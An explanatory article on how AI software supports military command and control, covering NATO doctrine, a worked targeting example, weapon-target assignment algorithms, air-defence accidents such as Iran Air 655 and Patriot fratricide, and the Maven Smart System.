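# AI in military command and control as defence technology grows more complex

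## What military command and control is and where AI enters it

Command and control is the authority a commander holds over military forces, together with the people, procedures and systems used to exercise it. It includes both a general's decision to hold one river crossing and give up another and the radio message that gives a gun crew its coordinates. Artificial intelligence (AI) enters it mostly as software for the officers and specialists on a commander's staff. These programs find objects in drone video, merge reports from many sensors, compare plans or draft orders. The armed forces of the United States and Ukraine use such software, as does NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states.

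NATO C2COE's *Mapping of C2* (2020), a study by the alliance's centre of expertise on command and control, found that NATO's only agreed definition of the term was in a glossary for communications specialists, not in doctrine, the published guidance on how the alliance fights. Nearly the same wording now appears in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), which defines command and control as the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing and coordinating forces, and the carrying out of their orders. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, also cite a US definition that adds the means (personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures), and software belongs among these.

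Command and control are also separate. Command is the continuous work of giving subordinate organisations a direction and an aim. NATO calls it an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" and ties it to one person, who holds the authority and answers for the result. Control is authority over part of what other organisations do, including responsibility for making sure they carry out orders. A staff often exercises it on the commander's behalf. For example, a brigade commander exercises command by deciding that a bridge matters more than a fuel depot, while staff officers exercise control when they notice that an artillery battery has moved out of range and give its task to another. Most military AI is used for control, although a program that ranks plans for a commander comes close to command.

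### The staff's work and two ways of describing it

In every operation, a staff repeatedly gathers and combines information, works out what the force could do, writes and sends the commander's orders, and compares the result with the forecast. The commander guides the gathering by naming a few critical information requirements, which are questions whose answers affect decisions he or she expects to face. The staff then combines reports from many sources into one short, accurate summary, a process called fusion. Much of that summary appears on the common operational picture, a shared and current display of friendly, hostile and civilian positions. The staff then develops several courses of action, or candidate plans, and the commander picks one.

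John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, condensed this work into a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed, and a correct observation can still lead to a wrong conclusion at this step. According to Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Boyd first used the cycle to explain air combat in the Korean War, and generations of US doctrine then took from it the idea that the side that completes it faster and more accurately often succeeds. NATO also applies the model to disrupting an opponent's cycle, for example by jamming a radar to interfere with observing or using a decoy to interfere with orienting.

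The kill chain is narrower than Boyd's cycle and covers only the sequence from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces usually list its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) has a shorter set of core functions (find, fix, strike, exploit), where exploiting means using the opening that a strike creates. A logistics officer who reroutes fuel around a broken road goes through Boyd's whole cycle without any kill chain.

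Commanders do all this at three levels. At the strategic level, governments and the most senior headquarters set aims and provide resources. At the operational level, headquarters plan and run campaigns across a theatre. At the tactical level, units fight the battles. Trabucco and Larsen find AI decision support at the operational and tactical levels, in the headquarters that plan major operations and in the command posts of fighting units.

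Mission command links the levels of command. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) describes it as centralised intent with decentralised execution, in which the superior states the aim and the subordinate chooses how to reach it. An order in this style might read "keep the bridge open until Friday" and leave the method to the battalion. Mission command depends on trust, and on superiors who accept that subordinates will make some mistakes.

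### Who commands in NATO

National governments own the forces NATO uses, and ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian research institute, notes that most remain under national command until governments transfer them. Each government sets conditions on what its troops may do, where and for how long, and keeps full command of them even after the transfer. The North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a seat, holds political authority over the alliance and is supported by the Military Committee. Under them are two strategic commands. Allied Command Operations, at Mons in Belgium, plans and runs operations through three joint force commands and several specialised headquarters. Allied Command Transformation, at Norfolk in Virginia, is responsible for changing how the alliance will fight, including its capabilities, concepts and ways of operating (NATO, 2026). In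 February 2026 the allies agreed to put European officers in charge of all three joint force commands, while an American remains Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the top operational post. That September, the joint force command in Norfolk got its first British commander (NATO, 2026).

### One drone-launching unit, step by step

Suppose a hostile crew is launching attack drones at a bridge from an orchard 20 kilometres behind the front. The brigade defending the bridge has a surveillance drone, a radio direction finder and several ways of hitting back. All numbers in the example are invented.

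**Detecting.** The surveillance drone films the orchard. A computer vision model draws a box around each object in the video frames and gives it a label, a position and a confidence score. Similar models work on sound, radar, heat and radio traffic. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a product from the company Primer that, according to the company, filters music and other interference out of intercepted Russian speech and produces an English translation with a bulleted summary. Here it might supply a line in which two people discuss wind speed and a launch time.

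**Identifying.** The label "truck with launch rail" is weak evidence, since farm trucks also carry long metal frames. Data fusion combines separate reports, each with its time, place and error rate, into one object on the map with one probability. Suppose one truck in twenty in this district belongs to a drone crew, so the odds are 1 to 19. The vision model flags 80% of launch trucks but also 10% of farm trucks, so a flag multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. Then the direction finder picks up a drone control signal at the same spot. It does that for 60% of launch crews and 3% of other trucks, so the signal multiplies the odds by 20, to 160 to 19, or about 89%.

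That multiplication is valid only if the two sensors err independently. A decoy truck carrying a transmitter would fool both, and the screen would still show 89%. An analyst who suspects a decoy needs a different kind of evidence, such as film of the crew loading a drone.

NATO's common operational picture is meant to include protected sites and civilians as well as the two armies. To check for civilians near a target, software can combine maps, recent images, a list of protected sites and a weapon's danger area, then list everything inside that area, such as a farmhouse 140 metres from a targeted truck. Computer vision can count the people in the yard but not those under the roof, so "no persons detected" applies only to what the camera could see. Someone has to ask how old the image is and whether to watch the house for another ten minutes. NATO warns in its doctrine on the conduct of operations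 that commanders and planners need to understand the biases such tools may introduce.

**Choosing a response and a unit.** A large language model, an AI model trained on very large amounts of text, can draft courses of action from the commander's aim and the latest reports. The brigade could strike the truck, jam the control signal, or follow the truck back to its depot and strike that. The commander decides to strike the truck. An optimisation program, which searches for the best-scoring combination within fixed limits, then ranks the units using their positions, range, ammunition and other tasks. The rocket battery can fire in 4 minutes, but its danger area reaches the farmhouse. An attack-drone team needs 12 minutes and carries a much smaller charge. A fighter aircraft needs 30 minutes, and the truck's crew will probably drive off within 15.

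The program ranks the battery first if speed is the only criterion, and the drone team first if a rule also requires the farmhouse to stay outside the danger area. It works correctly in both cases. The moral and legal judgement was made earlier, when someone either wrote that rule or forgot to include it.

**Ordering and acting.** An AI agent is a model that can operate other software and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Given an approved decision and a set of permissions, it reserves airspace for the drone team, sends the order in the right format and moves the surveillance drone to where it can watch the result. Drinkall separates language models that answer a human decision-maker's questions, systems that suggest courses of action but can't execute them, and agents with authority to act. The same underlying model could fill any of these roles, depending on the permissions people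 give it.

**Assessing.** Computer vision estimates the damage from images taken before and after the strike, and a language model can turn the estimate into a report. NATO asks staffs to keep performance separate from effectiveness. A burning truck in the orchard is evidence of performance, but effectiveness would mean fewer drones at the bridge the next night, which pictures of the orchard can't show. If the launches resume from the next village, the staff starts the process again.

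The practical effect of an AI tool depends on where it sits in the decision cycle. Drinkall contrasts the US Army's TITAN ground station, which supports observing and orienting by gathering and displaying battlefield data, with planning tools built on language models, which affect the decision itself by proposing courses of action. An error in the battlefield data might put a wrong symbol on the map, where other evidence may still contradict it. Errors in a planning tool can be harder to notice, because users don't see the options it failed to list.

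### Advice to a person, or a weapon that selects its own target

Everything in the example up to the strike was a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends actions to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The two can share components. If the drone team's pilot picks out the truck on a screen and flies the drone into it, the vision model that found the truck was decision support. If the team instead sends up a munition that circles over the district and attacks whatever the same model labels as a launcher, the model is part of an autonomous weapon.

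Some weapons are borderline cases of autonomous weapons. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Wood and colleagues argue that such drones will often not be autonomous weapons in the proper sense, because the autonomy is a fallback for when direct control fails. Fully autonomous weapons are not new either. They cite Israel's Harpy, a munition that homes in on radar transmitters, as one of several older weapons that make the final selection of a target within limits people set in advance.

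They argue more broadly that objections to one kind of system often don't apply to the other. With last-mile autonomy, the main worry is whether the system will reliably hit the right target. Decision support raises that worry too, and adds others about the person receiving the advice, who may accept it too readily. They would like these debates to avoid the word "AI" as far as possible and name the system and its job instead. That goes too far for everyday use, but a claim about "military AI" is hard to test if it doesn't identify the system. How much say a person keeps, from approving every strike to supervising many, is a separate question that applies to both kinds.

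"Planning" also has two meanings. Planning an operation means working out beforehand what forces will do, and in what order, to reach a given goal. The brigade does it in minutes, while a joint force command may take months. Defence planning means deciding years ahead what forces and equipment will be needed, for example whether an ally should have twice as many air-defence batteries in the 2030s. AI has a place in both, but the data are different and so, by a wide margin, is the time available to check the output. NATO's doctrine for planning operations puts AI support for targeting in an annex on future considerations, as one item for planners to integrate.

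### Where the software came from

Machines have done part of this work since the 1950s, when the US Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their data over telephone lines to very large computers, operators picked out aircraft on a screen with a light gun, and the computers calculated courses for the interceptors. Decision-support systems followed in the 1970s. Wood and colleagues describe the early ones as intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added more expert knowledge. Under network-centric warfare, a US idea of the late 1990s, units would share what their sensors detected so that one unit could aim using another's data. By 2017 drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon set up Project Maven to search it with computer vision. The Maven Smart System, which US forces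 and NATO now use, grew out of that project. Programmers wrote the rules for SAGE, whereas Maven's vision models learned theirs from labelled images, which makes it harder to explain why a particular truck got a particular label.

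## How complexity pushes command work towards machines

A military force gets harder to command when it has more parts, more kinds of parts and more links between them, and when its commander has less time to respond. A staff can measure all four factors, and each can vary independently. A convoy of a thousand identical trucks on one road has many parts but only one kind and few links. An air-defence crew facing a single missile has very little to track but perhaps only a minute to respond.

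Ukraine's drone force shows how quickly parts, kinds and links multiply. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types. Four hundred types make 79,800 possible pairs (400 × 399 ÷ 2). Most pairs never need to exchange data, but any two drones that share a radio channel or airspace affect each other, even if nobody planned it. A strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using its onboard camera, typically takes three to six people, including a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. CSIS argues that the whole force would be "ungovernable" without a common software layer, which in Ukraine is the battlefield system Delta.

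The volume of data also outgrows what people can review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* repeats a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a US satellite-imaging company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from Maxar's satellites. Taken literally, this means that keeping up would require about 31,000 analysts. The estimate comes from a firm that sells imagery, and it covers everything the satellites photographed, including much that no staff would want to look at. But Maxar has launched more satellites since, and the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar does.

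### Weapons against threats

Options grow faster still, and a standard problem from air defence shows why. Given some interceptors and some incoming threats, which interceptor should fire at which threat? Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write the aim like this:

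minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The letter i stands for an interceptor and j for a threat. Vⱼ is the value lost if threat j gets through. The probability that interceptor i destroys threat j is pᵢⱼ, so the probability that the threat survives that shot is 1 − pᵢⱼ. The decision variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor i fires at threat j and 0 if it doesn't, and each interceptor must be assigned exactly one threat. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so interceptors that fire elsewhere drop out of the product Π, leaving the probability that threat j survives every shot fired at it. Multiplying this by Vⱼ gives the expected loss from that threat, and Σ adds up the expected losses from all threats.

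Take a cruise missile with a value of 10, a drone with a value of 6, and two interceptors. Interceptor 1 destroys the missile with probability 0.8 and the drone with probability 0.5. For interceptor 2 the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. That leaves four possible assignments:

| Interceptor 1 fires at | Interceptor 2 fires at | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| missile | drone | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.8 |
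| drone | missile | 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7.0 |
| missile | missile | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 6 = 6.8 |
| drone | drone | 10 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.9 |

The best assignment sends interceptor 1 at the missile and interceptor 2 at the drone, for an expected loss of 3.8. This result depends on the values the staff chose. If they had given the drone a value of 1 instead of 6, the best assignment would fire both interceptors at the missile and let the drone through, for an expected loss of 1.8 instead of the 2.3 from splitting them. The best assignment changes when the drone's value falls below about 1.7, so the person who sets that value is also deciding whether to defend the building the drone is heading for.

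With ten interceptors against ten threats, each interceptor has ten possible targets, so there are 10¹⁰ possible assignments. A computer that checked a billion assignments a second would finish in ten seconds. With twenty interceptors against twenty threats, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, and the same computer would need more than three billion years.

### What computational hardness means in practice

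Even a sensible program, which would not check every possible assignment, is likely to have trouble with weapon-target assignment. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper on a related problem in handling hazardous materials, credits the mathematicians Lloyd and Witsenhausen with showing that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a computer can quickly check whether a proposed assignment keeps the loss below a given limit, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such an assignment in every case. "Quickly" means that the computing time grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem rather than exponentially. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems for which no quick method is known.

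Hardness in this sense describes the worst cases as problems grow, so the problems an air-defence commander actually faces may still be solvable, and a good answer can be easier to find than the best one. In the small example, it is enough to follow a crude rule and assign each interceptor in turn to the threat where it reduces expected loss the most. Interceptor 1 would reduce the loss by 8 against the missile or 3 against the drone, so it takes the missile. Interceptor 2 would then reduce it by 1.2 against the missile or 4.2 against the drone, so it takes the drone. The rule won't always find the optimum, but a person could follow it on paper. For a fixed number of targets, *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* gives an approximation scheme that lets the user choose how close to the optimum the answer must be while keeping the computing time manageable.

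Exact methods have also improved much. The earlier *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reports optimal solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and almost optimal ones for 200 of each within a few seconds. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) solved problems with 10,000 of each on a laptop. Their program starts with a small set of patterns, each a group of interceptors aimed at one threat. It finds the best mix of those patterns, uses the result to work out which missing patterns would lower the loss, adds them and repeats. If the answer includes fractions of an interceptor, the program splits the problem into smaller ones and discards any that can't beat a solution it already has.

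Pytlak and colleagues used this method on an ordinary desktop processor to solve a problem with 400 weapons and 400 targets in about half a second, and one with 10,000 of each in about three minutes. The problem is still hard, though. With 5,000 targets, increasing the number of weapons from 5,000 to 7,500 raised the solving time from 22 seconds to more than 19 minutes.

All of this assumes that the defender knows every threat at the start and fires only once. In the dynamic version, the defender fires in several rounds, sees what has survived and chooses again. Planning exactly for every possible run of hits and misses becomes unmanageable, and Pytlak and colleagues report that earlier approximate methods needed several hours for about 60 weapons and 60 targets. Their method plans all the remaining rounds as if nothing unexpected will happen, carries out only the first, then checks the result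 and plans again. With 400 weapons, 400 targets and three rounds, the first plan took under three seconds, and checking between rounds roughly halved the value of the surviving targets. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, checking made almost no difference because the defender ran out of weapons either way. The tests leave out new threats that arrive after the first round, which a real defender would have to expect.

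### The argument for AI in command

The usual case for giving command work to machines has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Options and data outgrow what a staff can handle.
2. The time available to respond is shrinking.
3. Software can sort the options and data reliably enough.
4. So command needs AI.

Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), supplied a theoretical basis for the claim about staffs. His law of requisite variety relates the number of disturbances that can hit a system to the number of responses its controller has. Suppose an enemy has twelve kinds of attack, the defender has three responses, and each response leads to a different outcome against each attack. The defender then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below four (12 ÷ 3), and at most one of those is the outcome he wants. He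 needs twelve responses to reduce the number to one. On this view, a headquarters that can notice and do only a few things will lose control of part of what happens to it, and software is one way to expand what it can notice and do.

The weak point is the supposition about outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page in an online encyclopaedia of systems theory, objects that buffering reduces variety without any matching variety in the controller. A bacterium survives in a complicated environment with only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly. A net over a supply road similarly stops many kinds of small drone without anyone having to identify them first. Heylighen's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* adds that a controller must be able to pick the right action, which gets harder as the choices multiply. A commander with 400 types of drone has more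 possible responses than one with four types, but will find it harder to choose among them.

More data can also make decisions worse. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, draw on organisational research which found that extra information improves decisions up to a point and then degrades them. They want AI to condense reports from the field and pass each level of command only what it needs. No staff can view all of Maxar's imagery or compare 10²⁶ assignments, but these numbers prove less than they suggest, because a staff only needs a way to find the few images and options that matter. The main danger is then leaving out some of those that do.

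The premise about time holds for only some command work. Air defenders already faced short deadlines, with only minutes in 1988 and about one minute in 2003. The brigade in the orchard example had a quarter of an hour, and a campaign plan can take months. Where time is short, a fast program can also free up some of it. Looking before firing again halved the loss in the three-round tests, and that is possible only if the planning takes seconds.

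Whether software is reliable enough depends on which part of the job it does. An assignment program can be trusted to do the calculation once it has the values and probabilities. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and their accuracy depends on correct identification. If a program misidentifies an airliner as a bomber, it will assign the best interceptor to the airliner.

There is more evidence that AI speeds up data sorting than that it makes it more accurate. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Matei and Reed cite student trials in a simulation at the US Military Academy in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing on it from 11.0 minutes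 to 7.7. Exercises and classroom simulations are very different from combat, and neither result shows how often the faster process picked the wrong target.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. They show that some parts of control need software, but not that the software has to be AI as most people now use the word, since an assignment program follows explicit mathematical steps and doesn't learn from examples. They also don't show that command needs software, since a person still judges the value of the building under the drone.

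### Normal accidents

Automation may also add to the complexity it is supposed to manage. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the general case in the 1980s with his theory of normal accidents. It concerns systems whose parts interact in ways that designers and operators can't foresee, and which are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event sets off the next with little time or slack to step in. In such a system, small faults eventually combine into a disaster, however careful everyone is. Safety measures can't fully solve this, because tight coupling requires central control, while unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise. If Perrow is right, a command network that links every sensor to every weapon and runs at machine speed is likely to produce accidents.

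The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 is a much-discussed test case. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft and matched weapons to them automatically. The crew identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, although it was climbing. The Vincennes fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

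In his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the airliner had been in the air for seven minutes and that the warship's captain had less than five minutes to decide what to do. He also wrote that the ship's Aegis system had performed as designed and collected accurate data. Events were so tightly coupled that the captain had little time to decide, and the crew misread the situation despite the accurate data.

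Two details look like Perrow's unforeseen interactions. First, an operator picked up an identification signal that pointed to an F-14. It may have come from another aircraft, because his equipment did not follow the airliner automatically and may still have been listening near the airfield. Second, the system may have reassigned the airliner's track number, the label it used for that aircraft. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) describes a reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a US Navy officer. In it, Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's number, 4474, with one that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had entered. When the crew asked about 4474 moments later, the number belonged to a US Navy aircraft that, unlike the airliner, was descending, to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman.

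Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems of this kind, had foreseen at least one of the problems. Aegis displayed altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, during a battle. Jaffe told Ding that he argued for a rate-of-change display in the mid-1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it. After the shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended looking into such a display. The chairman doubted that the altitude report alone had settled the captain's decision, given the gunboats, the unanswered radio warnings and the lack of time, so a better screen might not have saved the airliner. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* records, however, that David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, thought the airliner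 had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. First, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar or other equipment without hurting anyone. About a week after that, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot still did its main job well. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused any damage.

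The board blamed a chain of failures. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. These conditions invite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Patriot's largely automatic design suited a mass missile attack, but in Iraq its nine missile engagements took place among some 41,000 friendly flights. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

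Ding finds that Perrow's theory fits only part of these cases. It fits the F/A-18 case best. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks", false missile trajectories that would have been hard to discover during development. The theory fits the Tornado case less well, because testers had already found that Patriot could misidentify aircraft as radar-seeking missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training. According to the rival theory of high reliability organisations, experienced crews and a strong safety culture can keep dangerous technology safe. Ding doubts that a better crew could have done much with a minute to decide and a faulty identification system.

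His own explanation is that the Pentagon bought software in a fixed sequence, from requirements to design to testing, and let operators comment only when changes had become too expensive. His counterexample is the Kabul airlift of August 2021. The US Air Force's planning software began to fail because there were so many flights, and its in-house developers repaired it within 12 hours with help from the people using it. This is one success against several failures, and errors in this tool would have diverted a plane, not fired a missile. His argument still has some force as a reply to Perrow, since it puts much of the blame on faults that people knew about and could have fixed.

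This argument has less force for newer software. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from a US advocacy group, points out that Aegis and Patriot run on if-then code, so engineers can trace afterwards why an input produced a given output. They can't do this with Maven's vision models. Talking with operators earlier would help there too, but it can't reveal a fault that neither the operators nor the engineers can see.

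### Simplifying the force instead

Armed forces could try to reduce the complexity itself by buying fewer types of equipment, giving the equipment they have common interfaces, and letting subordinates decide more for themselves.

Common interfaces are the most promising of these. Connecting every pair of Ukrainian drone types directly would take 79,800 translators, more than anyone could write, but with one shared format 400 would be enough. Much of the burden on US staffs also came from incompatible systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in 2026 that before tools like Maven his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, but CSIS also describes analysts consulting printouts from terminals in different places. Common formats would remove a good part of that work without any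 AI.

Building a joint command network is mostly a problem of organisation. CSIS finds that the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building their own version, and that drone makers ship separate control software for their own products. In May 2026 the Army brought major contractors to Fort Carson in Colorado to connect their systems through open interfaces. CSIS calls this a step in the right direction but a patch on a fragmented architecture.

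Buying fewer types of drone would cut training and repair work and make the commander's choice easier. But under Ashby's law, a force needs enough variety in its responses to match the variety of threats it faces. If its drones all use the same radio link, the force is easy to supply, but an enemy can also jam the drones easily.

Delegation makes the calculation far smaller. One headquarters with 100 interceptors and 100 threats has 10²⁰⁰ possible assignments. If ten units each take ten interceptors and ten threats, each unit has 10¹⁰. Mission command works on much the same principle, and Matei and Reed defend it by arguing that a subordinate who knows the aim needs far less data than the headquarters does. The drawback is that units can't easily use each other's weapons. In the two-interceptor example, if interceptor 1 belongs to the unit facing the drone, interceptor 2 belongs to the unit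 facing the missile, and each unit handles its own threat, the expected loss is 7.0 instead of 3.8. The units can swap targets over a reliable link, but if jamming cuts it, 7.0 may be the best they can do.

The Defense Science Board recommended both simpler rules and better technology for Patriot. It called for repairing the friend-or-foe system, giving operators more control, and setting up safe return corridors, which are agreed routes for friendly aircraft flying home. A corridor makes identification easier for every battery along it and needs hardly any computing.

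A force can simplify its own formats and ranks, but that does not reduce the number of weapons an enemy launches. By CSIS's count, Russia sent 222 cruise and ballistic missiles and about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of more than 170 drones a day.

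## How targeting and battle management software works

The Maven Smart System is mostly a map to its users. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, compared it to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. White dots mark objects, and each dot gives the object's position, its elevation, what it is and whose side it is on. Palantir, a US data company, built the software and sells it to the Pentagon as a service. The software handles targeting, which means choosing what to strike and matching a weapon to it. It also handles a growing part of battle management, which means running a force's activities during an operation.

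In the older way of working across incompatible systems, an analyst reads data from several displays and types it into yet another system. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the US congressional audit agency GAO, calls this "swivel chair" analysis. Maven puts the whole sequence, from first sighting to strike, on one screen.

### From data feed to strike

The sequence starts with data feeds. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, drew on 179 of them in 2024, according to Manson's book, as cited by CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The feeds carry drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents, often in formats specific to one sensor. The software must convert them into a common description of what, where and when before it can put them on one map. According to *Building the Tech Coalition*,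 a Georgetown University study (Probasco, 2024), the software also limits what each user sees by role and clearance.

Computer-vision models then search the video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Early models were bad at this. Manson told Democracy Now! that an object may cover as few as three pixels. Experienced analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the algorithms couldn't. In one early case, Microsoft dropped finer categories and kept only "people" and "vehicles", which did little to help users tell a fighter from a child. The models improved from 2022, when US forces used them to look for Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine. In one case, Ukrainian forces hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it.

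A person reviews the labels. In a March 2026 video, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how an object on the screen enters the targeting process, which he described as "left click, right click, left click" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Three clicks take a couple of seconds, so the quality of the check depends on what the person looks at before clicking. Soldiers can also reject a whole algorithm. Probasco found that operators noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and asked the developers to improve it, and that they sometimes switched algorithms off. This works for errors that form a pattern, but a single wrong label is harder to spot when the algorithm is otherwise working well.

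Someone must still decide whether a confirmed object is a lawful target and worth using a weapon on. In the version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed, the software passes a request up the chain of command for approval.

For a given strike, an algorithm can then propose and rank the available aircraft, launchers or other assets, which the user compares by time to strike, distance and fuel. Ranking assets for one strike at a time can produce a poor plan when there are two strikes. Suppose aircraft A can reach the first target in 8 minutes and the second in 10, while aircraft B needs 9 minutes to reach the first and 30 to reach the second. Ranked one strike at a time, A goes to the first target and B reaches the second after half an hour. If they swap, both targets have an aircraft overhead within 10 minutes. This is a small case of the weapon-target assignment problem. If the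 program ranks assets for only one strike at a time, a person has to notice the swap.

After picking an asset, the user can send the order from the same screen and watch the result through the same sensors. The Corps' version also stores damage assessments, so analysts can later see what a strike did. The order can reach a unit on the move. In a recent exercise, according to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), an artillery brigade practised deploying a rocket launcher from a transport aircraft while receiving target data through Maven.

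### What language models add

Palantir connects large language models to Maven through separate software, its Artificial Intelligence Platform. The first of these models was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic and the Pentagon later disagreed, in 2026, over permitted uses.

The simplest gain is that users can ask questions in plain language instead of building a search from menus. An analyst might ask which trucks near a certain bridge have returned at night since Monday. The models can also absorb thousands of vision-model detections and find patterns over time, Sean Batir told Manson. Batir is a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from maps and images. A vision model can label a fuel truck in each of three videos, but finding the truck's routine requires comparing all three.

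Language models can also draft courses of action. In a 2023 demonstration by Palantir, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received several proposed plans and moved parts of one forward in the same window. The scenario was fictional and showed features Palantir was still planning, though CSIS notes that it matches Batir's account of what the models can do. Other tools let users ask questions about documents they upload or build assistants for particular jobs.

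Maven also helps US staff share intelligence with allies, which may save as much time as any of these uses. Staff have to check disclosure rules before they can show intelligence to an ally, and the process is notoriously slow. Maven has a portal that tracks requests, helps users consult the rules through a language model and sends releasable material to partners.

An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two factors multiply, the total gain is fiftyfold, but that can't apply to the human part of the job. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes to prepare, including 5 minutes for an officer to check the evidence. If the other 55 minutes of work were done fifty times faster, it would take about 1 minute. The whole job would then take about 6 minutes, a gain of about tenfold. Going much faster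 would require shortening the officer's check.

### From Project Maven to a program of record

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that set up the Project Maven team and put Drew Cukor in charge. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest. CSIS puts Palantir's entry shortly after Google's exit, and Probasco records that Palantir began as a subcontractor and later became a joint main contractor. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP, dates Palantir's entry to 2024, which is too late. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

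Project Maven began as a tool for intelligence analysts. Cukor wanted to tie intelligence more closely to operations, and he found an ally in Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer at the 18th Airborne Corps. The shift caused friction, partly because it probably used money that the intelligence staff had expected to spend on analysis. In 2022 the Pentagon divided most of the work between the NGA, which took over the vision models, and its own Chief Digital and AI Office.

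On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Palantir says the NGA's part of Maven has had that status since 2023. Feinberg's memo, which DefenseScoop obtained and reported in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), also tied the software to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). This is the much larger US effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies.

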